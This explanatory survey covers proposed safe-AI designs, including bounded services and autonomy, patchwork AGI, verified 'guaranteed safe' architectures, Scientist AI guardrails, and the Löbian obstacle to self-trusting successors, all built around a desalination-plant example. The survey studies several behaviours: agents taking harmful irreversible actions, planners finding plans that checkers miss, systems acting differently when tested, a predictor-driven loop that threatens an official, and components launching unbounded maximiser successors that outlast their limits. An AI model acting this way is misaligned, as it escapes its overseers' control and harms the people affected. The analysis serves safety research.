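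A component of this kind would estimate the brine's spread in steps an engineer could follow, such as finding the current, estimating the mixing and calculating the salinity at the fishing ground. If the answer were wrong, the engineer could look for the faulty step. A later version of Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* recommends training language models for specific, predictable tasks, using them sparingly, and automating real workflows before attempting harder ones. Designers would not build a system whose behaviour they couldn't predict.

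Conjecture withheld most of the technical details in 2023 because it believed other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. The missing details make the proposal hard to assess. A trace that looks like human reasoning is useful only if the component actually reasons that way, and this is also in doubt for models trained by iterated amplification. A component confined to human-like steps might also miss solutions that no human would think of.

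*Bounded autonomy* is a less demanding approach that limits what a component may do without permission, but not how it reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places it in a wider scheme that separates three properties of an AI system: independence of action, breadth of scope, and competence at a task. A robotic lawn mower has a lot of independence but little breadth or competence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, has all three. Designers can limit any one of these properties by restricting the ways an agent affects the world, suppressing dangerous knowledge, or using a less capable model where the task doesn't need the best one.

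*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) applies such limits in a business system already in use. The model can request only operations on a published list, each in a fixed format, and separate software checks and executes them. In the city's project, a purchasing component might request a €4 million payment when the list allows payments of up to €50,000. The software would reject the request and return the reason, and the component could then ask an engineer for approval. In the paper's evaluation, such feedback made the model better at reaching correct outcomes. This is encouraging evidence that safety need not reduce usefulness, although it comes from the system's own developers and concerns office operations that are easy to list.

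*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers limits on whole groups of agents. It describes a *sandbox economy*, in which AI agents trade with one another inside a boundary. The boundary may be closed, or it may let some transactions through to the human economy. High-risk sectors might require agents to pass tests in a closed sandbox first. If people set no boundary, the agents take part in the existing economy.

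### General ability that nobody set out to build

Drexler expects general ability to belong to a collection of services that people direct. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, warn that it could also emerge in a collection that nobody directs. In their *patchwork AGI* hypothesis, AGI first appears in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. Together they can do an analysis that none could do alone. Standard communication protocols let agents find and hire others with the skills they lack. Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to build such networks to save money, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks.

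The change from a collection of tools to a general system could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a much better coordinating program. People might not notice when it happened. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, over a broad range of subjects. Another sign would be stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that included people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired human experts only for narrow jobs.

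Their argument that networks will become general first depends partly on how limited single agents remain. In December 2025 they wrote that most models could handle software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. METR, which tests AI systems, has since put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), though it considers its own test tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. If single agents keep improving at this rate, one might become general before any network does. But better agents also make better networks, so the hypothesis remains relevant.

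Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents trade, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They expect the combined defence to be robust if the layers fail in largely unrelated ways. The market rules are meant to make harmful behaviour unprofitable by letting people audit transactions and giving agents reputations they can lose. For example, an agent that sold the plant faulty filters would find fewer buyers.

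The first market rule is insulation: agents would have no direct access to the open internet, the financial system or critical infrastructure, and would receive outside data only through approved channels. People would check code, payments and messages before they affected anything outside. For the desalination plant, people might have to check thousands of ordinary orders. A city would be tempted to let small payments through automatically, and a hundred agents could then buy up the shoreline one parcel at a time. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the general problem as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

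### Whether people would prefer a single agent

Even if all these designs are safe, people may choose something more convenient. The writer Gwern Branwen and the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah argue that integrated agents will outperform assemblies of tools, and that people will therefore prefer them.

Every handover takes time and can lose information. If a survey finds soft ground on the seabed, a single agent could immediately change the intake, the budget and the permit application together. An assembly has to send new assignments to three components and perhaps wait for a council meeting. Training could increase the single agent's advantage, because developers can reward it for how well the finished plant works, while a component rewarded only for its drawings gets no feedback on how they affected the pumps. Critics also argue that a service that could do the hardest thinking,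 such as inventing a new kind of membrane, would already be as difficult to control as a general agent, while services without that ability would not achieve much.

Drexler's first reply separates urgent decisions from strategic ones. A component may need to close a valve within a second, but choosing where to build the plant takes months, and quality matters more than speed in that choice. An AI system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest an excellent option, so people lose little by keeping the final choice. He expects senior decision-makers to want to keep it anyway. This argument is most persuasive when there is time to deliberate, and less so if a rival can act on many good decisions while people are still considering one.

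In his second reply, Drexler accepts that one model may be able to do everything, and asks why people wouldn't use it to fill all the roles. Different prompts are often enough to create these roles, and checking takes computer time rather than salaried staff. He adds that simple, general methods have worked well for training models, which doesn't imply that every job should have a simple workflow. However, Kim and colleagues' experiments with agent teams suggest that the overhead of using several agents isn't always small, and designing a plant probably involves some work that divides well and some that doesn't.

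In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, written around the start of 2026, Drexler argues that developers have largely moved in his direction. He writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that coordinating them has become central. He quotes, among other sources, a 2024 statement by Berkeley AI researchers that compound systems increasingly achieve the best results. That supports the claim about components, but a compound system can also be an autonomous agent with a set of tools, so having several parts doesn't show that people choose the plans or that each part has a bounded task.

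The parts have also become less like the narrow services of 2019. After large language models arrived, Drexler conceded that they show one system can have very broad abilities, and that developers would probably build general agents. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* was reporting that leading systems had become more autonomous, general and intelligent. It also noted early incidents in which agents took harmful, irreversible actions their users had not anticipated. Drexler was largely right that developers would combine components, but the components have become more like the agents his critics expected.

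Turning a trained language model into an agent also takes little effort. A commenter on *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* observed that training GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers, while a single developer can write a short program that connects calls to such a model. That developer can leave out the critics and the human choice. Another commenter expected many people to build dangerous agents deliberately if powerful models became freely available.

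Drexler accepts that careless or malicious people may build dangerous agents even if others know how to build safe ones. He proposes using bounded services to design and deploy defences strong enough to stop such agents from achieving catastrophic goals. That wouldn't require a single dominant AI system, but he acknowledges that it may require more cooperation than people can easily achieve.

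## Separating prediction and planning from action, with a checker between them

In Drexler's open agency model, people choose among plans that AI systems have written and criticised. A stricter family of designs puts an automated check between the plan and the action. One component predicts the effects of an action, another searches for a plan, and a third carries out the plan only after a checker has found that it meets stated safety limits. No component both models the world and acts on it. Supporters hope this would let people use a very capable planner without having to trust it, because its plans have no effect until they pass the check.

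### One plan's route through the Open Agency Architecture

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple (davidad) separates three jobs. The first is to model the world and find out what people want, the second is to plan, and the third is to act in real time. He points to MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game and plans with it, as a sign that separating these jobs needn't make a system weak.

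The architecture was meant to produce AI capable enough to end the period in which someone might build a catastrophic system, but a plan for a desalination plant's brine outfall would go through the same stages.

1. *Modelling.* AI services turn measurements of currents, depth and salinity into formal models that people can read. Engineers and marine biologists review the changes, and a version-control system records what each of them has accepted and where they disagree.
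2. *Stating requirements.* Other services help the city and the local fishermen express what they want in the language of the models. One requirement might be that the salinity at the spawning ground has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding a set limit. Some of these services look for outcomes that meet every stated requirement but that people would hate, so that people can add what they forgot.
3. *Planning.* A reinforcement-learning system searches for policies that do well under different weightings of the requirements. A simulator confronts each candidate with the worst developments that the models allow.
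4. *Checking.* A model-checking program calculates a bound on how badly a policy could perform. Other AI systems may suggest where it should look first, which affects how long the check takes but not whether its result is correct.
5. *Bargaining and review.* A program works out what each policy is worth to each party and proposes a compromise. The parties read reports that compare it with leaving things as they are, and decide by some form of vote.
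6. *Acting.* The chosen policy manages the outfall in broad terms. It delegates the valves and pumps to policies with narrow tasks and very short horizons.

The architecture depends on four hypotheses. The first is that people can understand a world model accurate enough for the job. The second is that a list of readable conditions is enough to make disaster unlikely. The third is that the checking will become practical in time, and the fourth is that a time limit on the top-level policy will stop it from fixing the future permanently. In the post, davidad calls all four plausible and expects that if one were false, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. That seems right for the third hypothesis, because a missing proof is easy to notice, but it is less convincing for the first two. If the models omit poor mixing in the lagoon, or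 the requirements omit the spawning ground, the checker can still produce a valid proof.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of designs with the same core. In a *guaranteed safe* AI system, three parts together produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The paper ranks the possible versions of each part by how much safety each version would provide if it worked.

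| Part | Its job | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the system's outputs | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | A rule in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | A comprehensive formal definition written by hand |
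| Verifier | Shows how far the system meets the specification | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

They consider testing alone too weak for dangerous systems. Testers evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

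A safety specification also differs from a maximiser's objective because a system must be able to satisfy it completely, which is the same feature that makes a task bounded. Once the chance of excessive salinity is below 0.1%, the specification is met, and lowering the chance further doesn't satisfy it any better.

A verifier can be much simpler than the planner it checks. Suppose a plant keeps brine in a tank that overflows at 95 units. A control program drains 15 units in any hour that starts with more than 70, and the world model predicts that between 0 and 10 units flow in each hour. Nobody could test every way the inflow might vary over a year, but a proof that the tank won't overflow needs to cover only two cases, hours that start with more than 70 units and hours that don't.

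- If an hour starts with 70 units or less, at most 10 flow in, so it ends with at most 80.
- If it starts with between 70 and 80 units, the program drains 15 and at most 10 flow in, so it ends with at most 75.

A tank that starts with 80 units or less therefore ends every hour with 80 or less. Even if all 10 units arrive before the draining starts, the level can't go above 90. Researchers call a compact object like the limit of 80 a *certificate*. The planner can find it by guesswork or with a neural network that nobody understands, because anyone can check the two cases. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a program for checking formal proofs in general takes a few hundred lines of code.

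If a storm sends in 30 units, a tank that held 70 would reach 100 and overflow, even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and, if they don't, hand control to a simpler backup system. The plant could likewise measure the inflow and close the intake when the inflow exceeds 10 units an hour.

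### How an error in the world model enters the bound

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then a plan proven to meet its specification in the model over n steps will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

A verifier may also allow some probability of harm, h, even if the model is right. The total probability of harm is then at most

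h + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the verifier has proved that the outfall plan has at most a 0.01% chance of damaging the spawning ground.

| Steps the proof covers | Chance of a model error at each step | Bound on harm in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (one a month for three years) | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 (about one a day) | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

Nearly all of the risk in each row comes from the model. If the city paid for a proof that lowered h from 0.01% to 0.001%, none of the figures in the last column would visibly change.

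The formula also requires ε to be right for the plan the planner chose, and a value averaged over ordinary plans may be far too low. The maximiser at the start picked the lagoon because the scoring formula was most wrong there. In the same way, a planner that searches for plans a checker will accept can find bad ones that the checker fails to catch. A commenter on the davidad post made this point about a proposed proof, arguing that anything able to find a suitable policy also puts the theorem under adversarial pressure.

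One defence is to check each plan against a set of models. Suppose three models of the coastal currents give the lagoon outfall a 0.01%, 0.05% and 40% chance of exceeding the salinity limit, and the city considers them 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% likely. The weighted average risk is about 0.05%, so the plan would pass a 0.1% limit. A checker that requires the risk to be below 0.1% in every model would reject it. The architecture combines ordinary probabilities with this worst-case reasoning. The aim is to make the set broad enough to include a model close to reality, but narrow enough that some useful plans still pass. If the set has no model with poor mixing, the checker would still approve the lagoon plan.

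### How accurate the model has to be

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, calculate the accuracy needed for a more demanding guarantee. Their agent makes decisions for a society, and it judges each resulting state by a welfare score based on how satisfied people say they would be. Its policy is *probably approximately aligned* if, with high probability, the expected total welfare is within a tolerance t of the best that any policy could achieve. They prove that a computable policy of this kind exists if, for every state and every action, the KL divergence between what really happens and what the model predicts is less than

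(t / ΔW)² · (1 − γ)⁴ / 8.

Here ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

If the city tolerates a loss of a tenth of the whole range and sets γ at 0.9, so that roughly the next ten steps matter most, the limit is 0.000000125. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the model would have to predict a probability between about 49.975% and 50.025%. With γ at 0.99, or roughly a hundred steps, the prediction would have to be a hundred times closer to 50%. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a less accurate model might still lead to good decisions, but the theorem would no longer guarantee them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out that measuring the model's accuracy exactly requires already knowing the true model, so in practice one would have to rely on a cautious estimate.

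They doubt that such policies could become a main tool for social decisions, and offer a filter for other agents as a weaker alternative. The filter lets an agent take an action only if, with high probability, good decisions afterwards could still achieve a chosen minimum of welfare. To allow for mistakes, the action's estimated value must clear the requirement by a margin, and the part of the margin that covers model error is

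2ΔU · √(d/2) / (1 − γ)²,

where ΔU is the range of welfare in one step and d is the largest KL divergence, provided that d is small.

Suppose that welfare runs from 0 to 1 at each step and γ is again 0.9, so totals run from 0 to 10. If the model's largest error is to give a 50% event a probability of 50.5%, the margin is about 1. If it gives that event 55%, the margin is about 10, which is the entire range. The guarantee still holds, but the filter refuses every action, including those needed to supply a city with water. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a poor enough model has this effect.

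### A predictor that blocks harmful actions

A designer who can't get a proof might settle for a trustworthy estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *Scientist AI* that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Its world model generates theories to explain what people have observed. A second part, the *inference machine*, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. It is meant to weigh all the plausible theories to avoid becoming confident in one too early.

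The Scientist AI can act as a guardrail for another AI system in three steps.

1. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that a proposed action would violate at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

Suppose a control component proposes doubling the brine discharge for one night to test a pump, and the rule is "do not damage the fishery". If damage means only killing large numbers of fish, the risk of breaking the rule is 0.02%. If it also includes a smaller catch next year, the risk is 0.6%. The guardrail blocks the test because 0.6% is above its threshold of 0.1%. The component may then propose a smaller discharge, or an engineer may decide which interpretation the city intended.

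The predictor must also distinguish what is true from what people write. A contractor's report may claim that the brine disperses within a kilometre. Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor to treat the report as an observation that needs explaining. The claim may be true, or the contractor may have made it to get paid. Training a language model to continue text creates no comparable pressure to separate what is true from what people write.

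As with a quantilizer, limiting the risk of each action does not limit the combined risk of many actions, so the guardrail would also need to check longer plans or keep a running total of the risk.

### How training is meant to keep goals out

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system can be dangerous in the way they fear only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. The Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent but to have very few ways to affect the world and no goals.

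The Scientist AI's training uses a fixed set of data, and only changes to its internal parameters can improve its score. A reinforcement-learning agent can increase its reward by changing its surroundings, perhaps including the device that measures the reward. The Scientist AI could not raise its score this way, because events in the outside world don't affect that score.

The training objective also has a single best solution, in which every well-formed question has one correct probability. A predictor that has reached it can't choose among several correct answers to get an outcome it likes. There are two exceptions. The probability of Y given X is

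P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X),

so if X is impossible, the formula gives 0/0 and any answer fits. The guardrail should therefore reject questions with contradictory or extremely unlikely premises.

The other exception is a prediction that changes what it predicts. Suppose the city asks how likely its main contractor is to go bankrupt. Banks would keep lending if the predictor published 5% and stop if it published 90%, so either forecast would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking instead for the probability of bankruptcy if nobody ever saw the answer, which removes the choice between the two forecasts. A second copy of the predictor can then estimate whether releasing that answer would do harm.

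The Scientist AI also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't accumulate knowledge about its own situation or follow a plan from one question to the next. Its initial beliefs favour short theories. A theory that needs ten extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable than the same theory without the agenda. Planning a takeover would also use computing capacity that the network needs for accurate predictions.

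These arguments apply better to an ideal predictor than to a real one. Bengio and colleagues accept that a trained network will only approximate the best solution, though they expect more computing power to bring it closer and make it safer. The argument about short theories resembles BoMAI's assumption that undesirable world models need more memory, and it has the same weakness. Adding an agenda to a good theory makes it longer, but training might still find a compact network that predicts well partly by pursuing a goal. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

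The version they plan to build first has even less protection. It adapts an existing language model to estimate risks and explain them briefly. Such a model has learned by imitating people and may have picked up human-like goals, so they want to train a later version from scratch.

### A predictor that becomes an agent through use

A predictor without goals can still be part of a system that has a goal. For example, a short program could query the predictor every hour for the probability that each possible next step would get the plant open by December, then carry out the step with the highest probability.

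| Next step | Plant opens by December | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| File the permit as planned | 81% | 0.01% |
| Hire a second contractor | 84% | 0.02% |
| Threaten the permit officer | 93% | 60% |

The predictor answers every question honestly, and the program threatens the officer. Together they are a maximiser. If the program also adds the latest news to each question, the system gains the memory and awareness of its situation that the predictor lacks. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger themselves and note that a user could create such an agent accidentally. They also warn that merely asking for plans may bring back dangerous instrumental goals.

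They reply by having another copy of the predictor check the questions and answers. With a harm threshold of 0.1%, this guardrail would withhold the third option, and the program would hire the second contractor. They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards, which a copy of the same predictor is. But two copies will probably make the same mistakes, like identical critics in Drexler's model.

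A developer could also run the loop without a guardrail, just as one could leave out Drexler's critics. Bengio and colleagues say technical measures can't prevent this without laws and international treaties. They still suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails in place, might be a good starting point for people who insist on a general agent.

Scientific work may need less autonomy. In one proposal, the system suggests experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, people carry them out, and the results inform the next round of suggestions. This is also a loop, but people can refuse an experiment. How much protection that gives depends on whether they examine each suggestion or run every experiment without review.

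### Whether anyone can model and specify an open setting

A model of the tank only has to track one number, but a model of the whole desalination project would have to cover officials, banks, weather and local politics. An obvious objection is that nobody can write a reliable model of all that. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. An AI system that could carry out complicated plans against humanity would need accurate predictions, so if such systems are possible, good enough world models should be possible too. And every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit.

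The second reply isn't sufficient, because a dangerous AI system might predict people well with a neural network nobody can read, whereas a verifier needs a model people have reason to trust. The dangerous system also only has to predict what matters to its own plan, while the verifier has to cover every relevant way a plan could cause harm. The third reply is fair, but writing assumptions down doesn't make them accurate enough for a useful bound.

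To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours without giving them probabilities. The permit officer might approve the application, delay it or refuse it, and a plan would have to be safe in all three cases. This could work well for a safety limit, but it can't guarantee that the plant will open, because no honest plan succeeds if the officer refuses.

Specifications are also difficult to write. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a formal rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. A planner could also exploit any gap between the rule and its purpose. But they point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

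Davidad looks for conditions that would rule out the most important disasters and preserve a minimum of good things, such as everyone keeping their previous standard of living. This is a more modest aim than a complete account of human values. He compares these conditions to laws, which have reduced harm by setting fairly clear limits. But people constantly interpret laws and change them after they fail, whereas a specification for a very powerful system might have to work the first time.

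Narrower tasks avoid most of these problems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't produce certain pathogens and computers that provably refuse logins without the right credentials.

### From a gatekeeper for powerful AI to tools for verified software

Research funding has also moved towards narrower tasks. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started and that replaced his early architecture. In its original 2024 thesis, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

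ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would no longer invest in specialised AI systems to use its mathematical tools. General AI systems had improved so quickly that ARIA preferred to put the effort into the tools. ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award to a non-profit organisation that would have developed the machine-learning part, according to its *Safeguarded AI*.

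Nora Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and he became a technical adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann confirms that the £18 million went to the tools and adds a political reason for the change. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where software requirements are easier to write down than "do not damage the fishery".

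The toolkit is meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs in parallel, and to store a theorem only after checking its proof. In May 2026 this part of the programme was fully funded but still under development, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. One branch of the programme is therefore developing ways for people to examine both, such as having AI find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

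Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. The paper that introduced the design is a research plan. Its first stage is the adapted language model, and its long-term goal is the predictor trained from scratch. Anyone who builds the first stage will face the problem that Berdoz and Wattenhofer quantified, because a guardrail with poor estimates must either let some harmful actions through or block a great many useful ones.

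## Whether limited agents build limited successors

A limit on one component does little good if that component can start another one without the limit. Suppose the city's purchasing component may spend at most €50,000 on filters and must stop on Friday, but it can also rent computing power and run new programs. On Monday it starts a program that tries to obtain as many filters as possible, and gives it the password to a supplier's credit account. The purchasing component stops on Friday, well within its budget, but its successor keeps buying. A guardrail that checks only the first component's actions may detect only a small payment for computing time.

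Most of the limits described so far do not extend to an agent's successors unless the designer makes them do so. A myopic component gains nothing from what its successor does next month, but for the same reason it has no incentive to restrain that successor. A quantilizer is safer here if the people it learned from hardly ever launched autonomous programs, because launching one then has a very low base probability.

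### How a satisficer can end up as a maximiser

Building a maximiser is often one of the plans that pass a satisficer's threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argues that it may also be the easiest one. He compares the expected score U when a maximiser does the job with the expected score when a satisficer does it:

E(U | a maximiser is at work) ≥ E(U | a satisficer is at work).

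A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. So if the satisficer has any strategy that passes the threshold, handing the job to a maximiser also passes. When that strategy is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite its own code, turning itself into a maximiser is easier than following the strategy. Armstrong allows an exception for cases where others punish an agent specifically for being a maximiser.

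The inequality shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, not that it prefers to. But a commenter on the post described a game in which the satisficer's only plan that works is rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she refuses.

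Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her threshold. Before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would take the 10 instead and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally reaches her threshold only if she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss.

Her difficulty comes from judging each choice separately. An agent that chose a whole strategy at the start would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite itself. In this game it would act exactly as a maximiser does, but when several strategies pass the threshold, it can still choose among them in its own way.

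Other commenters objected to Armstrong's definition of a satisficer. If Sally counted paperclips only up to 9, 9 and 10 would be worth the same to her, so she would expect 8.5 either way and gain nothing by rewriting herself. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a capped score.

The danger doesn't depend on an agent rewriting itself. One commenter was more worried about a satisficer that builds a helper to gather resources, then stops when it reaches its threshold but leaves the helper running. Another pointed out that the helper need not be a maximiser, since a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself could do enormous damage without planning anything.

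### Agents with an upper limit as well

In *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, Armstrong (2017) describes a class of agents that generally don't turn themselves into maximisers. These agents choose whatever makes

f(E(U))

as large as possible, where the function f is neither wholly increasing nor wholly decreasing. In the simplest case, f is 1 when the expected score lies between two bounds and 0 otherwise. This agent is a *doubly bounded satisficer*. It has a reason not to become a maximiser of U if that would push its expected score above the upper bound. An ordinary satisficer has no such reason, because raising its expected score can never make a plan unacceptable.

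Suppose a component has to choose a delivery of 0, 5 or 10 pallets, and its expected delivery must be between 4 and 6. One of the three options, picked at random, will be unavailable. The component can decide in advance what to choose from each remaining pair, which gives it eight possible plans.

| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 10 and 0 | Average delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5.0 |
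| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |

Only the first two plans meet the target, and neither fits any consistent ranking of the options. Under the first, the component picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. A maximiser with any preference among the three deliveries would have to rank them consistently, so it could not follow the first plan. A maximiser with no preference could follow it, but could equally follow any of the others.

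An agent that avoids becoming a maximiser may still change into something else. Armstrong calls this design "highly unstable" and expects that such agents will usually modify themselves very quickly. Suppose the deliveries are 0, 4 and 11 pallets, and the expected number must be strictly between 4 and 6. The first plan still averages 5. But if the component waits and learns that the 11 pallets are unavailable, it can only choose between 0 and 4, and no mixture of those averages more than 4. So it has a reason to commit itself in advance. It may also have a reason to erase information about the deliveries, so that its successor chooses at random and the average is 5.

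An upper bound also allows dangerous successors. A component that must end up with 55 to 65 filters could build a successor that maximises the probability that the stock is in that range. This successor would have reason to recount the filters endlessly and guard the warehouse. Like an agent with an aspiration set, the component could also meet its range with a lottery, here between starting a maximiser and starting a program that does almost nothing. Armstrong acknowledges that the design doesn't exclude such lotteries.

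### Why an agent cannot prove its own proofs trustworthy

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied tiling in agents that take an action only after proving it safe, meaning that it either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing important. The agent writes its proofs in a *formal system* T, a set of axioms and rules for writing proofs that a computer can check. The agent's rule for acting tiles if the agent can approve a successor that follows the same rule, that successor can approve another, and so on.

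They also required that the parent not have to predict exactly what its successor will do. If the parent had to work out every decision in advance, it would already have done the successor's thinking, and the successor could hardly be smarter than the parent.

Suppose the parent is considering a successor that will run the plant's pumps and use the same system T.

1. The parent reads the successor's program and proves that it will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
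2. The parent needs to prove something stronger, that the successor will take an action only if the action really is safe.
3. To get from one to the other, it needs the principle that whatever T proves safe is safe.
4. It needs this principle for every action, because it doesn't know which proofs the successor will find.
5. The parent itself reasons in T, so T would have to prove that T's own proofs can be trusted.

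Löb's theorem rules this out. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. So unless T can already prove a statement, it can't prove that its proofs of that statement are reliable. This limitation is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Logicians have standard methods for constructing such self-referential sentences. The notation □L means "T proves L".

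1. If T proves L, then T proves □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. T also proves □L, because it can verify that it has found a proof. Together these give a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning, so T proves □L → □φ.
2. Now suppose that T trusts its proofs of φ, so that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves □L → φ.
3. That is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
4. Since T has proved L, it also proves □L.
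5. From steps 2 and 4, T proves φ.

Let φ be "opening the brine valve fully is safe". If T could prove that all its own proofs are sound, it would also prove φ and that 0 equals 1. The agent's safety rule would then permit every action.

One attempted repair fails in just this way. Suppose the rule calls an action acceptable if it is safe, or if T proves it acceptable:

acceptable(x) ↔ safe(x) or □acceptable(x).

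The definition guarantees that if T proves an action acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves every action acceptable, however dangerous, even though the definition seems to allow a long chain of proofs only if it ends in a proof of safety.

### Weaker successors and two ways round the obstacle

A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T+1 be T with the added principle that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 add the same principle about T+1, and so on. A parent with T+3 can approve a successor with T+2, which can approve one with T+1, which can approve one with T. The agent with T cannot approve another agent with T. Even if the first parent used an infinitely high level, which would let it trust every finite one, its successor would have to use some particular finite level, and the level would drop with each successor after that.

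Each generation also loses mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones, and the player eventually wins no matter what order the heads are cut in. Peano arithmetic, a standard system for reasoning about whole numbers, can prove this for a hydra of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. It can prove the general statement if it is given the added principle that its proofs are true. A successor without that principle therefore cannot solve a problem that its parent could.

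Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to avoid the decline. The first uses an endless series of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each trusts the next and none trusts itself. Unconditional trust would fail because T₀ could renumber its own proofs as proofs in T₁ and so end up trusting itself. Each system Tₙ therefore trusts the next one only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger system, such as standard set theory. T can check this for any particular number but cannot prove it for all numbers. Every generation then keeps at least the strength of T, but the first agent also proves that some number does encode such a proof, so it believes that standard set theory is inconsistent.

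The second method adds an unknown whole number k. The parent trusts the successor's proofs if k is greater than zero, but lowers k by one when it accepts a conclusion. A successor's proof that covers the next ten steps therefore assures the parent of only nine. People outside the system can show that k may be as large as they like, so the chain can continue for any number of generations. It isn't clear, though, what k would mean to an agent making a practical decision, such as whether to open a valve.

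A designer could also avoid the obstacle by setting separate rules for changes inside the agent and actions in the outside world. But an agent forbidden to rewrite its own program could build a machine that rewrites the program from outside.

The obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its successors, not what it can build. An agent that doesn't require proof can start as many successors as its access allows, including bad ones.

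### The 2025 results for agents that use probabilities

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he had no proof that agents reasoning this way would tile. Demski and colleagues offer several such proofs. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties at one moment trusts itself at later moments. The same definition of trust covers people deciding whether to trust an AI system. It also covers an AI system that is content to leave people's decisions alone, which Demski and colleagues treat as a central part of corrigibility.

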